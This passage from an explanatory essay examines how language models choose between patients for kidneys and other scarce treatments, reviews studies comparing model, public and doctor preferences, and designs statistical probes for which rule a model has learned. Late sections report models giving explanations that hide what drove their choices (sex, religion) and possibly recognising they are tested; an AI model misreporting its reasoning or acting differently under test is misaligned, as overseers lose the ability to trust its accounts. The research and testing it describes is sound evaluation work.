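People as a group ranked the patients in the opposite order in both cases, because they let a bad enough record on two features outweigh a good one on the third. Even the models' fixed priorities could depend on the set-up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when they couldn't.

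The models differed most from people on the comparisons that had divided the participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. Counting working hours is close to judging patients by their social usefulness, which Persad and colleagues would consider only in an emergency.

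### Training models on people's choices

*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can bring a model's choices closer to the public's. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models that anyone can download, using answers from 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study. They trained the models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested how well they predicted the last ten. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. Its last row gives the result for a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions.

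| Model | Two options: before | Two options: after | Coin flip allowed: before | Coin flip allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | | 78% | | 64% |

The untrained models were barely better than chance, which is 50% with two options, at predicting individual answers. Training on a few thousand examples made them much more accurate, but the best of them only matched the decision tree, so whatever they had learned about medicine and ethics from other text seems to have added little. No method could come close to 100% accuracy, because people disagree and the examples did not identify who was answering.

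Fine-tuning also led the four models to answer often with a coin flip, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting.

Showing a model one person's answers without further training worked much less well. Dickerson and colleagues gave larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%, while a small neural network trained on the same 20 answers reached 82%. The surgeon's adviser that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine would therefore need training on the surgeon's past decisions, since pasting them into one of these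 chatbots would not be enough.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy people's choices rather than their principles, so predicting those choices better does not always lead to better decisions. If the examples had included company directors and cleaners, the model would also have learned any unnoticed preference for directors.

### Responsibility without a penalty

In August 2026, Hosseini and colleagues published a study of 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. Seven of the models can either answer straight away or first work through the problem in writing, which developers call reasoning. The researchers tested those seven both ways, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the cases that Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues had used to study responsibility and kidneys.

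In the first set of cases, where one patient had been passed over for a kidney because of an unhealthy habit, models and people both rated the patient as responsible for the habit, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. In the second set, the patient had given up the habit and could expect to do as well as the other patient after a transplant. People gave the kidney to the patient without the habit about two-thirds of the time. Models that reasoned did so 9.4% of the time, and other models did so 24.7% of the time. Overall, the models chose a lottery in 82.6% of cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of deciding by the habit at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9.

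Hosseini and colleagues call this the *judgment–consequence gap*: the models rate patients as responsible, but those ratings don't affect who gets treated. However, the near-perfect agreement on responsibility comes from the first set of cases, in which the models allocated nothing. In the second set, the models on average rated patients as less responsible than people did, so a difference in judgment could explain some of the difference in allocation. Comparing the results for patients who knew the risk and those who couldn't easily have known it helps separate these explanations. People's average ratings differed by no more than about 0.6 points between the two patient groups, so the table gives one figure for people.

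| Question | People, all groups | Models, patient knew the risk | Models, patient could not easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit (1 to 7) | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Unfair to decide by the habit | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Kidney to the patient without the habit | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

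When the patient knew the risk, the models held the patient about as responsible as people did for both the habit and the kidney failure, but still gave the kidney to the other patient less than a quarter of the time. In these cases, there is a real gap between the models' judgments of responsibility and their allocations, but it first appears in their judgments of whether missing out on the kidney would be the patient's own fault. When the patient could not easily have known the risk, the models assigned much less responsibility, so a lottery follows from their judgment.

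Hosseini and colleagues added cases in which a person or an AI system had wrongly told the patient that the habit was harmless. The models treated these patients much like those who could not have known it was harmful. The source of the bad advice made almost no difference.

Reasoning increased how much responsibility the models assigned, but it also raised their use of the lottery from 81.5% to 88.0%. Two models account for most of that rise. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the patient without the habit 2% of the time, down from 33%, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 46% of the time, down from 59%. The other five models chose that patient at most 5% of the time even without reasoning, so reasoning could not have lowered that rate much.

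The researchers also examined explanations from five configurations and found 279 answers in which a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose a lottery. In 97% of these, the explanation acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside, citing fairness. The researchers sorted the explanations with a keyword search, which is a coarse method here because any defense of a lottery is likely to mention fairness. A model's explanation also may not describe what produced its choice.

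Not every model followed the pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit and never drew lots. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the patient *with* the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for people. When the treatment was a hip replacement and smoking raised the risk of infection, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker 85% of the time, although it had always drawn lots for kidneys. This fits a system that counts a habit when the habit helps predict the outcome and ignores it when it is only a reason for blame. But few models shifted this way, and the average change was not statistically significant.

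### Why only one study found coin flips

Models almost never flipped a coin when Dickerson and colleagues let them, though people often had. In the later study, models drew lots far more often than people did.

The wording of the indecision option explains very little. Hosseini and colleagues relabelled it for five of their models, which chose it in 79% of cases when it was labelled "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 59% when it was "decline to choose". Dickerson and colleagues had also tried other labels, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", and indecision stayed rare.

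Hosseini and colleagues think the difference between the patients matters most. In the first study, the patients differed in age, dependents or drinking, which many people accept as reasons to choose one patient over another. In the second, the only difference was a past habit with no remaining medical effect. Some questions in the first study involved two patients who differed only in drinking, and the models usually chose the lighter drinker. But those questions did not specify that both patients would do equally well, so a model could have treated drinking as a proxy for prognosis.

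A detail in the first study supports this explanation. When models could not see their earlier answers, they flipped a coin a few times, and the coin flips Dickerson and colleagues describe were all on questions where the patients differed only in drinking. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time on two of these questions, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one.

The second study's format also encouraged lotteries. Its prompt combined two questions, who should get the kidney and whether deciding by the habit would be unfair, and each conversation covered many similar cases. When Hosseini and colleagues asked every question separately, the lottery's share fell from 83% to 64%, so the format accounts for some but not most of the result.

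The models also changed between the studies, and only Llama 3.3 was tested in both. Any difference in results could therefore come from the newer models, the different questions, or both. Giving the 2026 models the original 14 questions, with the coin flip included, would separate the two effects.

### Social facts that arrive late

A model may learn a patient's social circumstances after it has judged the medical facts. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Updates* with GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model read about two patients with the same condition and the same amount to gain. Treatment had an 85% chance of working for patient A and a slightly lower chance for patient B. The instructions told the model to focus on clinical considerations and to divide a probability of 1 between the patients. The researchers then added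 one sentence, for example that A had no dependents and B was a primary caregiver, and asked again.

All four models moved towards B when B was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background. They tended to move away from B when B was the older patient, and sex made no difference. GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to B in 81% of runs when B was a caregiver and in 64% when B was from a lower-income background. Such switches were rarer when the medical difference between the patients was larger. An irrelevant fact, such as whether a patient's case number was odd or even, had no effect.

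The same sentence had a much smaller effect when GPT-5-mini was given it in a fresh conversation along with the medical facts. Stating that B was a caregiver then raised the share of runs that favoured B by only 2.5 percentage points. Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model asked the same question twice treats the new sentence as a hint that it should matter. DeepSeek V4 Flash was an exception, and its choices often shifted more in a fresh conversation.

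The income result favours poorer patients, even though economic status was among the features that participants in Chan and colleagues' first ventilator survey most often wanted doctors to ignore. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to show the opposite preference, sparing executives over homeless people. A designer who checked only for favouritism towards the rich would miss this bias towards the poor.

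Newer models may not behave this way. Gibson and colleagues ran small checks on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the facts and conditions most likely to cause a shift, and found no shift in these three models. GPT-5.4-mini shifted slightly for caregivers. The checks covered only two of the eight social facts, so they don't rule out shifts on the others.

### Doctors as the standard of comparison

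A medical AI system might be expected to share the judgment of doctors as well as the public. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American doctors. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options and involved a conflict between at least two of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will.

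In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and their answers were no more likely to vary when the doctors disagreed. Their written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before giving the same recommendation again.

Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each doctor and model gave to the four values, much as other researchers have done for age and drinking. Eight models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group.

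These weights depend on someone's judgment about which values each option serves. When other doctors relabelled the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, though the models closest to and furthest from the doctors were mostly the same. The 25 doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. The study is therefore better evidence that some models differ from these doctors than of which value any particular model ranks first.

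A third study appears to show that models have a general preference for equality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 invented cases based on real rare diseases, each with two defensible options that served different values. Every model chose justice more often than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. Most of these choices were for what the researchers call equal resource distribution, and fewer favoured the patients in greatest need.

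Zhao and colleagues define equal distribution by asking whether a very expensive therapy takes up too large a share of a limited budget, which is different from holding a lottery between two patients. A model that chooses equal distribution may deny one patient a treatment costing $2 million a year so that money remains for others. The same model could still rank two kidney patients by age. The study does not compare the models with people, so it can't show whether the public would choose differently.

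The models may also have favored justice so often because of who was making the decision. In the answers from OpenAI's closed models, about nine in ten justice dilemmas involved a committee. The odds that these models chose the option respecting the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But nobody tested the same story with only the decision-maker changed, so other details could explain the difference.

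### A failure of alignment or a defensible principle

Researchers call a system *aligned* when it acts on the values people intend it to have. By that standard, the lotteries in Hosseini and colleagues' study look like a failure, because people mostly favoured the patient without the habit. A hospital that used one of these models to predict public opinion would get the wrong answer.

Hosseini and colleagues also see a danger for doctors. A doctor may agree with a model that a patient is responsible for their illness, and expect its recommendation to follow from that judgment. If the model then applies a different rule from the doctor's, their earlier agreement makes the difference easy to miss. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that current training shapes individual answers without teaching a model how people get from a judgment to a decision.

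If many hospitals used the same model, its developer's training decisions could also become a rule for allocating kidneys without any patient, doctor or legislature having agreed to it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that training that penalises answers that look discriminatory could plausibly produce a preference for lotteries, though they doubt this is the whole explanation. Some developers also openly ask for equal treatment. Chandak and colleagues quote Anthropic's document on the values it wants its Claude models to have, which includes "equal and fair treatment of all individuals".

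The models may instead be right to set blame aside. People had no clear view on whether deciding by the habit was unfair, so a lottery contradicts their choices but not a principle they stated. The models' answers were also more consistent than people's, since the models rated deciding by the habit as unfair and mostly avoided it.

This defence is strongest for patients who could not easily have known the risk, because even luck egalitarianism gives little support for putting them last. People still usually put these patients last, while the models seldom did. If the public's choices came from disapproval of drinking and drugs, training a model to match those choices would make the model worse.

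Hosseini and colleagues describe the difference without taking a side, because ethicists don't agree that blame should affect treatment. On the evidence so far, ignoring blame when both patients would do equally well is a defensible rule, which means excluding the habit and choosing by lottery. But the models don't apply this rule reliably enough for a hospital to depend on them. They chose lotteries much less often when the questions were asked one at a time, and a hospital that switched to Llama 4 Scout would get nearly the opposite policy. A hospital that wanted the rule would have to adopt it openly and build it into the system, whichever model it used.

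The models' answers on dependents are much harder to defend. People favour the parent in both their choices and their stated principles, while someone who thinks dependents should not count would want a system to ignore them every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers fit neither view, since it favoured patients with fewer dependents and changed its answers when the patients swapped places. GPT-5-mini's answers also fit neither view, since it favoured a caregiver mainly because the caregiving was mentioned in a second message.

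## Testing which rule a system has learned

A hospital can't look up how much weight a language model gives to social status, so it has to infer the rule from the model's answers. The model may follow the tradeoffs in people's choices or the principles people state, or it may exclude status altogether. Each feature needs its own test, since a model could defer to the public on patients' dependents and still exclude status.

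### Why easy cases prove nothing

Suppose the hospital describes two patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey: a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, and a 70-year-old who often drank and has had skin cancer. A system that follows people's choices picks the younger patient. So does one that follows their stated principles, because people named age, drinking and health as features that should count. A system that excludes age also picks the younger patient, because the older one often drank and has had cancer. Since all three rules predict the same answer, the hospital can't tell which one the system has learned, however often it repeats the test. Dickerson and colleagues found that models and people agreed at the top and bottom of the ranking, which is compatible with any of the three rules.

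A useful test needs a feature, such as social status, on which people's choices differ from their stated principles. In the invented survey, 64 out of 100 people chose the company director over the cleaner, though 90 said that status should make no difference. Race would work less well because, when Wilkinson and colleagues described a white and a Black patient, the people who picked one split almost evenly. A system that copied their choices would look much like one that ignored race.

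The hospital should measure the choices and principles of the public it serves before it tests the system. The evidence that people really favour those with high status comes from responses to drawings of executives and homeless people in car crashes, and people may judge kidney patients differently.

### Counterfactual pairs

The basic tool is a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ only in the feature being tested. In one version, a company director (patient A) and an office cleaner (patient B) need the same kidney. In the other, they swap jobs. If the system gives the kidney to the director both times, the job decided the case, but if it gives the kidney to patient A both times, something other than the job decided it.

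*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes a stricter standard from 2017 called counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction must stay the same when someone changes a protected attribute such as race. The definition relies on a causal model, so changing a person's status would also change its effects, such as where the person lives. Accurate causal models are hard to build, so changing only the job title and testing proxies separately is easier.

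### Six probes and their predictions

The table shows what each rule predicts for status. A "lean" means the director is chosen more than half the time across both versions of the pairs. A system that copied the invented public's proportions would choose the director 64% of the time, while one that ranked patients by score would always choose the director.

| Probe | Follows choices | Defers to principles | Excludes status |
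|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between director and cleaner | Lean towards the director | Even split | Even split |
| Same pair, with a lottery on offer | Director more often than cleaner, perhaps with some lotteries | Lottery | Lottery |
| Forced choice, with equal medical prospects stated | Lean remains, if the public's does | Even split | Even split |
| Job replaced by an address in a rich or poor district | Lean towards the rich district | Even split, if the public's principle covers wealth | Even split if the exclusion covers proxies, otherwise a lean |
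| Direct question: should status count? | Yes or no | No | Probably no |
| Forced choice, after a prompt that this public wants directors first | Lean stays about the same | Shifts to the director | Stays even |

The forced choice distinguishes following public choices from the other two rules, unless the system treats a patient's job as a clue to health. Testers can check for this by stating that the patients have equal medical prospects, as Wilkinson and colleagues did for age. If the system then stops favoring patients by job, it was using status as a proxy for health, and the hospital could give it a proper medical estimate instead.

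Offering a lottery shows whether a preference was only a second choice, as favouring women may have been for many people in Bigman and Gray's surveys. Such a preference would be harmless only if the lottery were always available. But choosing the lottery does not show that a system defers, because a system trained on the choices of people who could flip a coin might draw lots just as often.

Replacing the job with an address detects a system that can still favour high-status patients because its designer only deleted job titles. Asking a language model directly whether status should matter is weak evidence by itself, because the model was trained on many statements that it should not and can repeat them however it chooses between patients. The question is useful alongside the forced choice, because a model that answers "no" and still favours directors has reproduced the public's contradiction.

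Only the last probe distinguishes a system that defers to the public from one that excludes status. Its prompt might report a survey in which nine in ten people the hospital serves said company directors should come first. The system that defers should now choose the director, while the other's choice should not change.

A shift could also mean the model follows any hint it receives. To check, the tester can attribute the same opinion to people with no say in the hospital's policy, such as the residents of another country. A system that defers to its own public should shift much less in response to this version. The tester should also put the survey result in the opening instructions of a new conversation, to avoid the effect Gibson and colleagues found when facts arrived in a second message.

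If the prompt about directors doesn't change the model's choices, the model may just be hard to steer. The tester can check by telling it that this public thinks dependents should *not* count. If that changes its choices about parents, it is more likely that the model excludes status. If that has no effect either, the tester still can't tell which of the two rules the model learned.

Some systems will not fit any of the columns. A model that favours directors in one set of cases and cleaners in the next has no stable rule, and a hospital would also want to know that.

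### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a system chooses the director 60% of the time. To tell this from an even split, the tester needs enough cases that chance would seldom produce so large a lean. With the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, the number of cases is:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 sets the chance that a system with no lean fails the test at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a 60% lean at 80%. With 194 cases, the director has to win at least 111 before the tester can reject an even split. Smaller leans take many more cases to detect, with a 64% rate requiring about 98 and a 55% rate about 783.

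Running several probes makes a false alarm more likely. Chan and colleagues divided their significance threshold by the number of features they tested. Dividing the threshold by six here would raise the number of cases needed from 194 to about 300.

An even split is harder to establish than a lean. If the director wins 97 of 194 cases, the true rate probably lies between 43% and 57%. That range excludes the invented public's 64% but not a lean of three or four points, which could still deprive some cleaners of a kidney. Narrowing the range to three points either side of 50% would take about 1,070 cases.

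#### Repeated samples are not new cases

The formula assumes independent cases, which asking one question 194 times does not provide. Dickerson and colleagues asked each model 14 questions 60 times each, which gave 840 answers per model but only 14 cases. The models seldom varied their answers, so most of the repeats added little. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the model would favour directors among patients with other ages, illnesses or waiting times.

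In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a better design to look for hidden influences on seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They tested each influence on 766 to 2,500 different applications and took one answer per version. When they added a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A test with 194 cases would probably have missed this effect.

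They analysed the answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the decision changed between the two versions and measures whether more changed in one direction than in the other. For the director and the cleaner, the tester would count the cases where the director won both times and the cases where the cleaner did, leaving out those where the same patient won both times.

Testing both versions of each case, with the jobs swapped, can take far fewer answers. Suppose a system lets status decide one case in five and otherwise picks the same patient whichever job each one has. If the tester assigned the jobs at random and asked about each case once, the director would win 60% of the time, and the tester would need 194 cases to detect that. With both versions of each case, about 40 cases would usually be enough, because the director would win both versions of around eight and the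 cleaner would win both versions of none. This reduction depends on the system being consistent. If it chose at random each time with a 60% lean towards the director, the tester would need about as many answers as when asking about each case once.

### Order, wording and role

Two patients who differ only in their jobs are nearly identical, and models often choose between such patients by position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. Some questions offered the same investment twice. Nine of the models nearly always picked the same label on these questions, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating identical options alike.

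Buchanan and Foster corrected for the effect of position by presenting every question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds. Suppose the log-odds in favour of patient A are 1.2 when A is the director and 0.8 when A is the cleaner. Position contributes 1.0, the average of the two, and the job contributes 0.2, half the difference. Without the position effect, the model would choose the director about 55% of the time.

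The correction works only if the model sometimes picks each position. If it always picks patient A, the director wins exactly half the cases, and a position habit looks like impartiality. When the tester can't see the model's internal scores, a small medical gap between the patients may lead the model to pick patient B in some cases. The gap has to stay small because social facts no longer made a meaningful difference when Gibson and colleagues made the gap in expected years of healthy life ten times as large as in their closest cases. A test for status should therefore use small gaps and give the medical advantage to the director in half the cases and the cleaner in the other half.

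Wording can change the size of an effect, or produce one. Gibson and colleagues described patients' backgrounds in neutral terms ("lower-income") or loaded ones ("disadvantaged" and "privileged"). With the loaded wording, GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to the clinically weaker patient in nearly every run. All four models also shifted more on race when the wording was loaded, but the wording made no notable difference overall on caregiving. A tester should write several neutral descriptions of each job, such as "runs a company" rather than "is a respected business leader", and check that the result holds for all of them.

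The role a prompt gives a model can change its task. Hosseini and colleagues prompted each model as if it were a survey participant, while Gibson and colleagues told theirs that it was advising a hospital. A model in the participant role might predict what participants choose, and so seem to follow people's choices even if it applied another rule as an adviser. The hospital should run the main test with the instructions it intends to use, then repeat it with other roles to see how much the result depends on them.

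A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to reduce this problem by making models carry out whichever task they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. A tester can't allocate real kidneys, but could mix the pairs into a long series of routine scheduling decisions.

### The gap between what models say and choose

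Researchers distinguish a model's *stated* preferences, which it reports, from its *revealed* preferences, which they infer from its choices. Comparing the two is like comparing answers to the direct question with answers to the forced choice. Recent work shows that the result depends on which answers the model is allowed to give.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values mattered more, and revealed preferences by having them choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They then ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

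When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlations between their stated preferences and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B's was about 0.2. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, its correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations rose too. Weak preferences had dropped out of the stated rankings, and the strong ones that remained agreed better with the choices. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below. Some models had declined to choose so often that few preferences were left to rank.

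The same model can therefore look fairly consistent or completely inconsistent, depending on the format. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, which is reasonable when the aim is to put values in order. In a test for status, leaving them out would discard the most important answer, because deference and exclusion both predict a lottery. The tester should count lotteries separately and report the result with and without that option.

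Asking models about their own weights also works poorly in medical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. From these decisions, they estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm, and they also asked the model for the same weights. The reported weights predicted 24% to 58% of a model's decisions, while the estimated weights predicted 61% to 82%. The comparison somewhat favors the estimated weights, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same decisions.

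Both studies give reason to doubt that a model will follow the prompt about the opposite principle. Yamin and colleagues told the models which weights to use, and their decisions usually changed in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's decisions changed in the wrong direction in an eighth of the settings when it reasoned at length and in a quarter when it reasoned very little. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to apply that ranking to the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. A prompt about one feature should be easier to apply than a ranking of 16 values, but these failures are a good reason to run the comparison with dependents before concluding that a model excludes status.

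### Whether the choices form a ranking

A model follows a set of tradeoffs only if its choices have a consistent order. Choices that form a cycle, like those of the participant who favoured directors only with an excuse, don't fit any set of scores.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in five models. They described pairs of wrongs, such as cruelty and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity in two orders. A single ranking fitted the answers in 36 of the 60 sets when the model only had to pick the higher-ranked wrong as worse at least half the time. When it had to do so 90% of the time, a single ranking fitted only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

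Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But averaging each model's answers across all its sets made four of the five models appear to have a clear ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of those from the separate sets. A tester who pooled every answer before looking for a tendency could likewise find a rule that the model never applied.

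Other studies found more consistent choices. In Buchanan and Foster's questions about investments, 11 of the 12 models ranked the options consistently more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on choices between questions to answer, and more capable models had fewer cycles, partly because weaker models often chose by position. The models Wasson and colleagues tested also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. Models probably rank options more consistently when a few numbers describe them than when the options are short stories about different kinds of wrong. Patients described by age, waiting time and job fall in between, so a tester should check for cycles separately in each presentation order before estimating any weights.

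Adding an option can change how often people or systems choose one existing option over another, even when their ranking is consistent. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others, and the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other often changed. A lottery is a more attractive addition, but it might also change how often the system picks the director over the cleaner when it still picks a patient. A forced choice between the two patients is therefore the safer way to measure how strongly the system favors one of them.

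Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Testers could check the whole procedure in a similar way, by training one model to copy people's choices, a second to apply whatever principle the prompt attributes to the public, and a third to ignore status. If the six probes could not distinguish these models, testers should not rely on them to identify the rule another model has learned.

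### What a model's reasoning can and cannot show

Reading the model's explanation would be simpler. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much this helps. They showed one model's answer to five other models, which had to predict how the first would answer a similar question. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, also showing the predictors the first model's explanation removed 11% to 37% of their errors. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

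One of the misleading explanations came from a crash scenario in the style of the Moral Machine. A car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept it on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The women survived both times, but a reader of the first explanation could not have known that sex played a part. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

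Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem in loan applications. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected an applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, then approved the same applicant with the same ratio after one sentence about religion changed. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision flipped. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was told in a hint that the answer to a problem was 4 and invented an intermediate step to reach it.

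These failures need not be attempts to hide prejudice. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out an influence because it is a summary. In some models, more than half of the explanations that researchers would have called unfaithful for omitting a hint were judged faithful by other tests. Giving the models a larger computing budget also made them mention hints much more often.

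A model's explanations are therefore useful for deciding what to test, but they can't replace testing. If a model selects the director and its explanation is a longer wait, the tester can swap the patients' jobs without changing their waiting times. If the model then selects the other patient with a different explanation, the first explanation was wrong or at least left out a factor that mattered.

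### Turning weights into sentences

Testing can show that a system has learned to favour directors, but not whether the people it learned from would endorse that preference. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a way to ask them, by turning the weights a model infers from a person's choices into sentences that the person can correct.

A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into a few named dimensions. For everyday moral dilemmas, it produced ten, including privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The method scores every option on each dimension and uses a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight a person gives each one. After each choice, the person sees short statements of what the model would infer from it. The final weights must fit the person's choices and stay close to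 the statements as the person left them.

The researchers tried this with 450 people, who each judged 20 pairs of actions. One group only made choices. For this group, the ten named dimensions predicted left-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random ones did. A second group could also keep or remove each statement, which added another 4.5 points. A third could change how strongly each statement applied, which added 2.3. Both groups that gave feedback preferred the summaries that reflected it.

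In a parallel study of 449 people choosing films, keeping or removing statements did not improve the predictions, yet people liked the resulting summaries even more than in the study of dilemmas. So people can endorse a description of themselves even when editing it has not made it better at predicting what they do.

For kidney allocation, the method could provide evidence the Moral Machine's sliders did not. A participant who had mostly chosen directors would see a sentence saying so and could keep or remove it. If most people removed it, designers would have good evidence that the public rejects the preference. If most kept it, it would be much harder to argue that the preference is an unnoticed bias. The tester would have to check that status was among the dimensions, since the language model that proposes them might leave it out. Some people might also remove the sentence only to look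 fair, so the answers should be anonymous.

Researchers would also need a different measure of success. Wojtowicz and colleagues counted an edit as an improvement if it helped predict the person's other choices. But someone who removes an unnoticed preference for directors may keep choosing directors, so the edit would make those predictions worse even though it was the correction the person wanted. It would be better to show people the decisions their edited weights produce and ask whether they accept those decisions.
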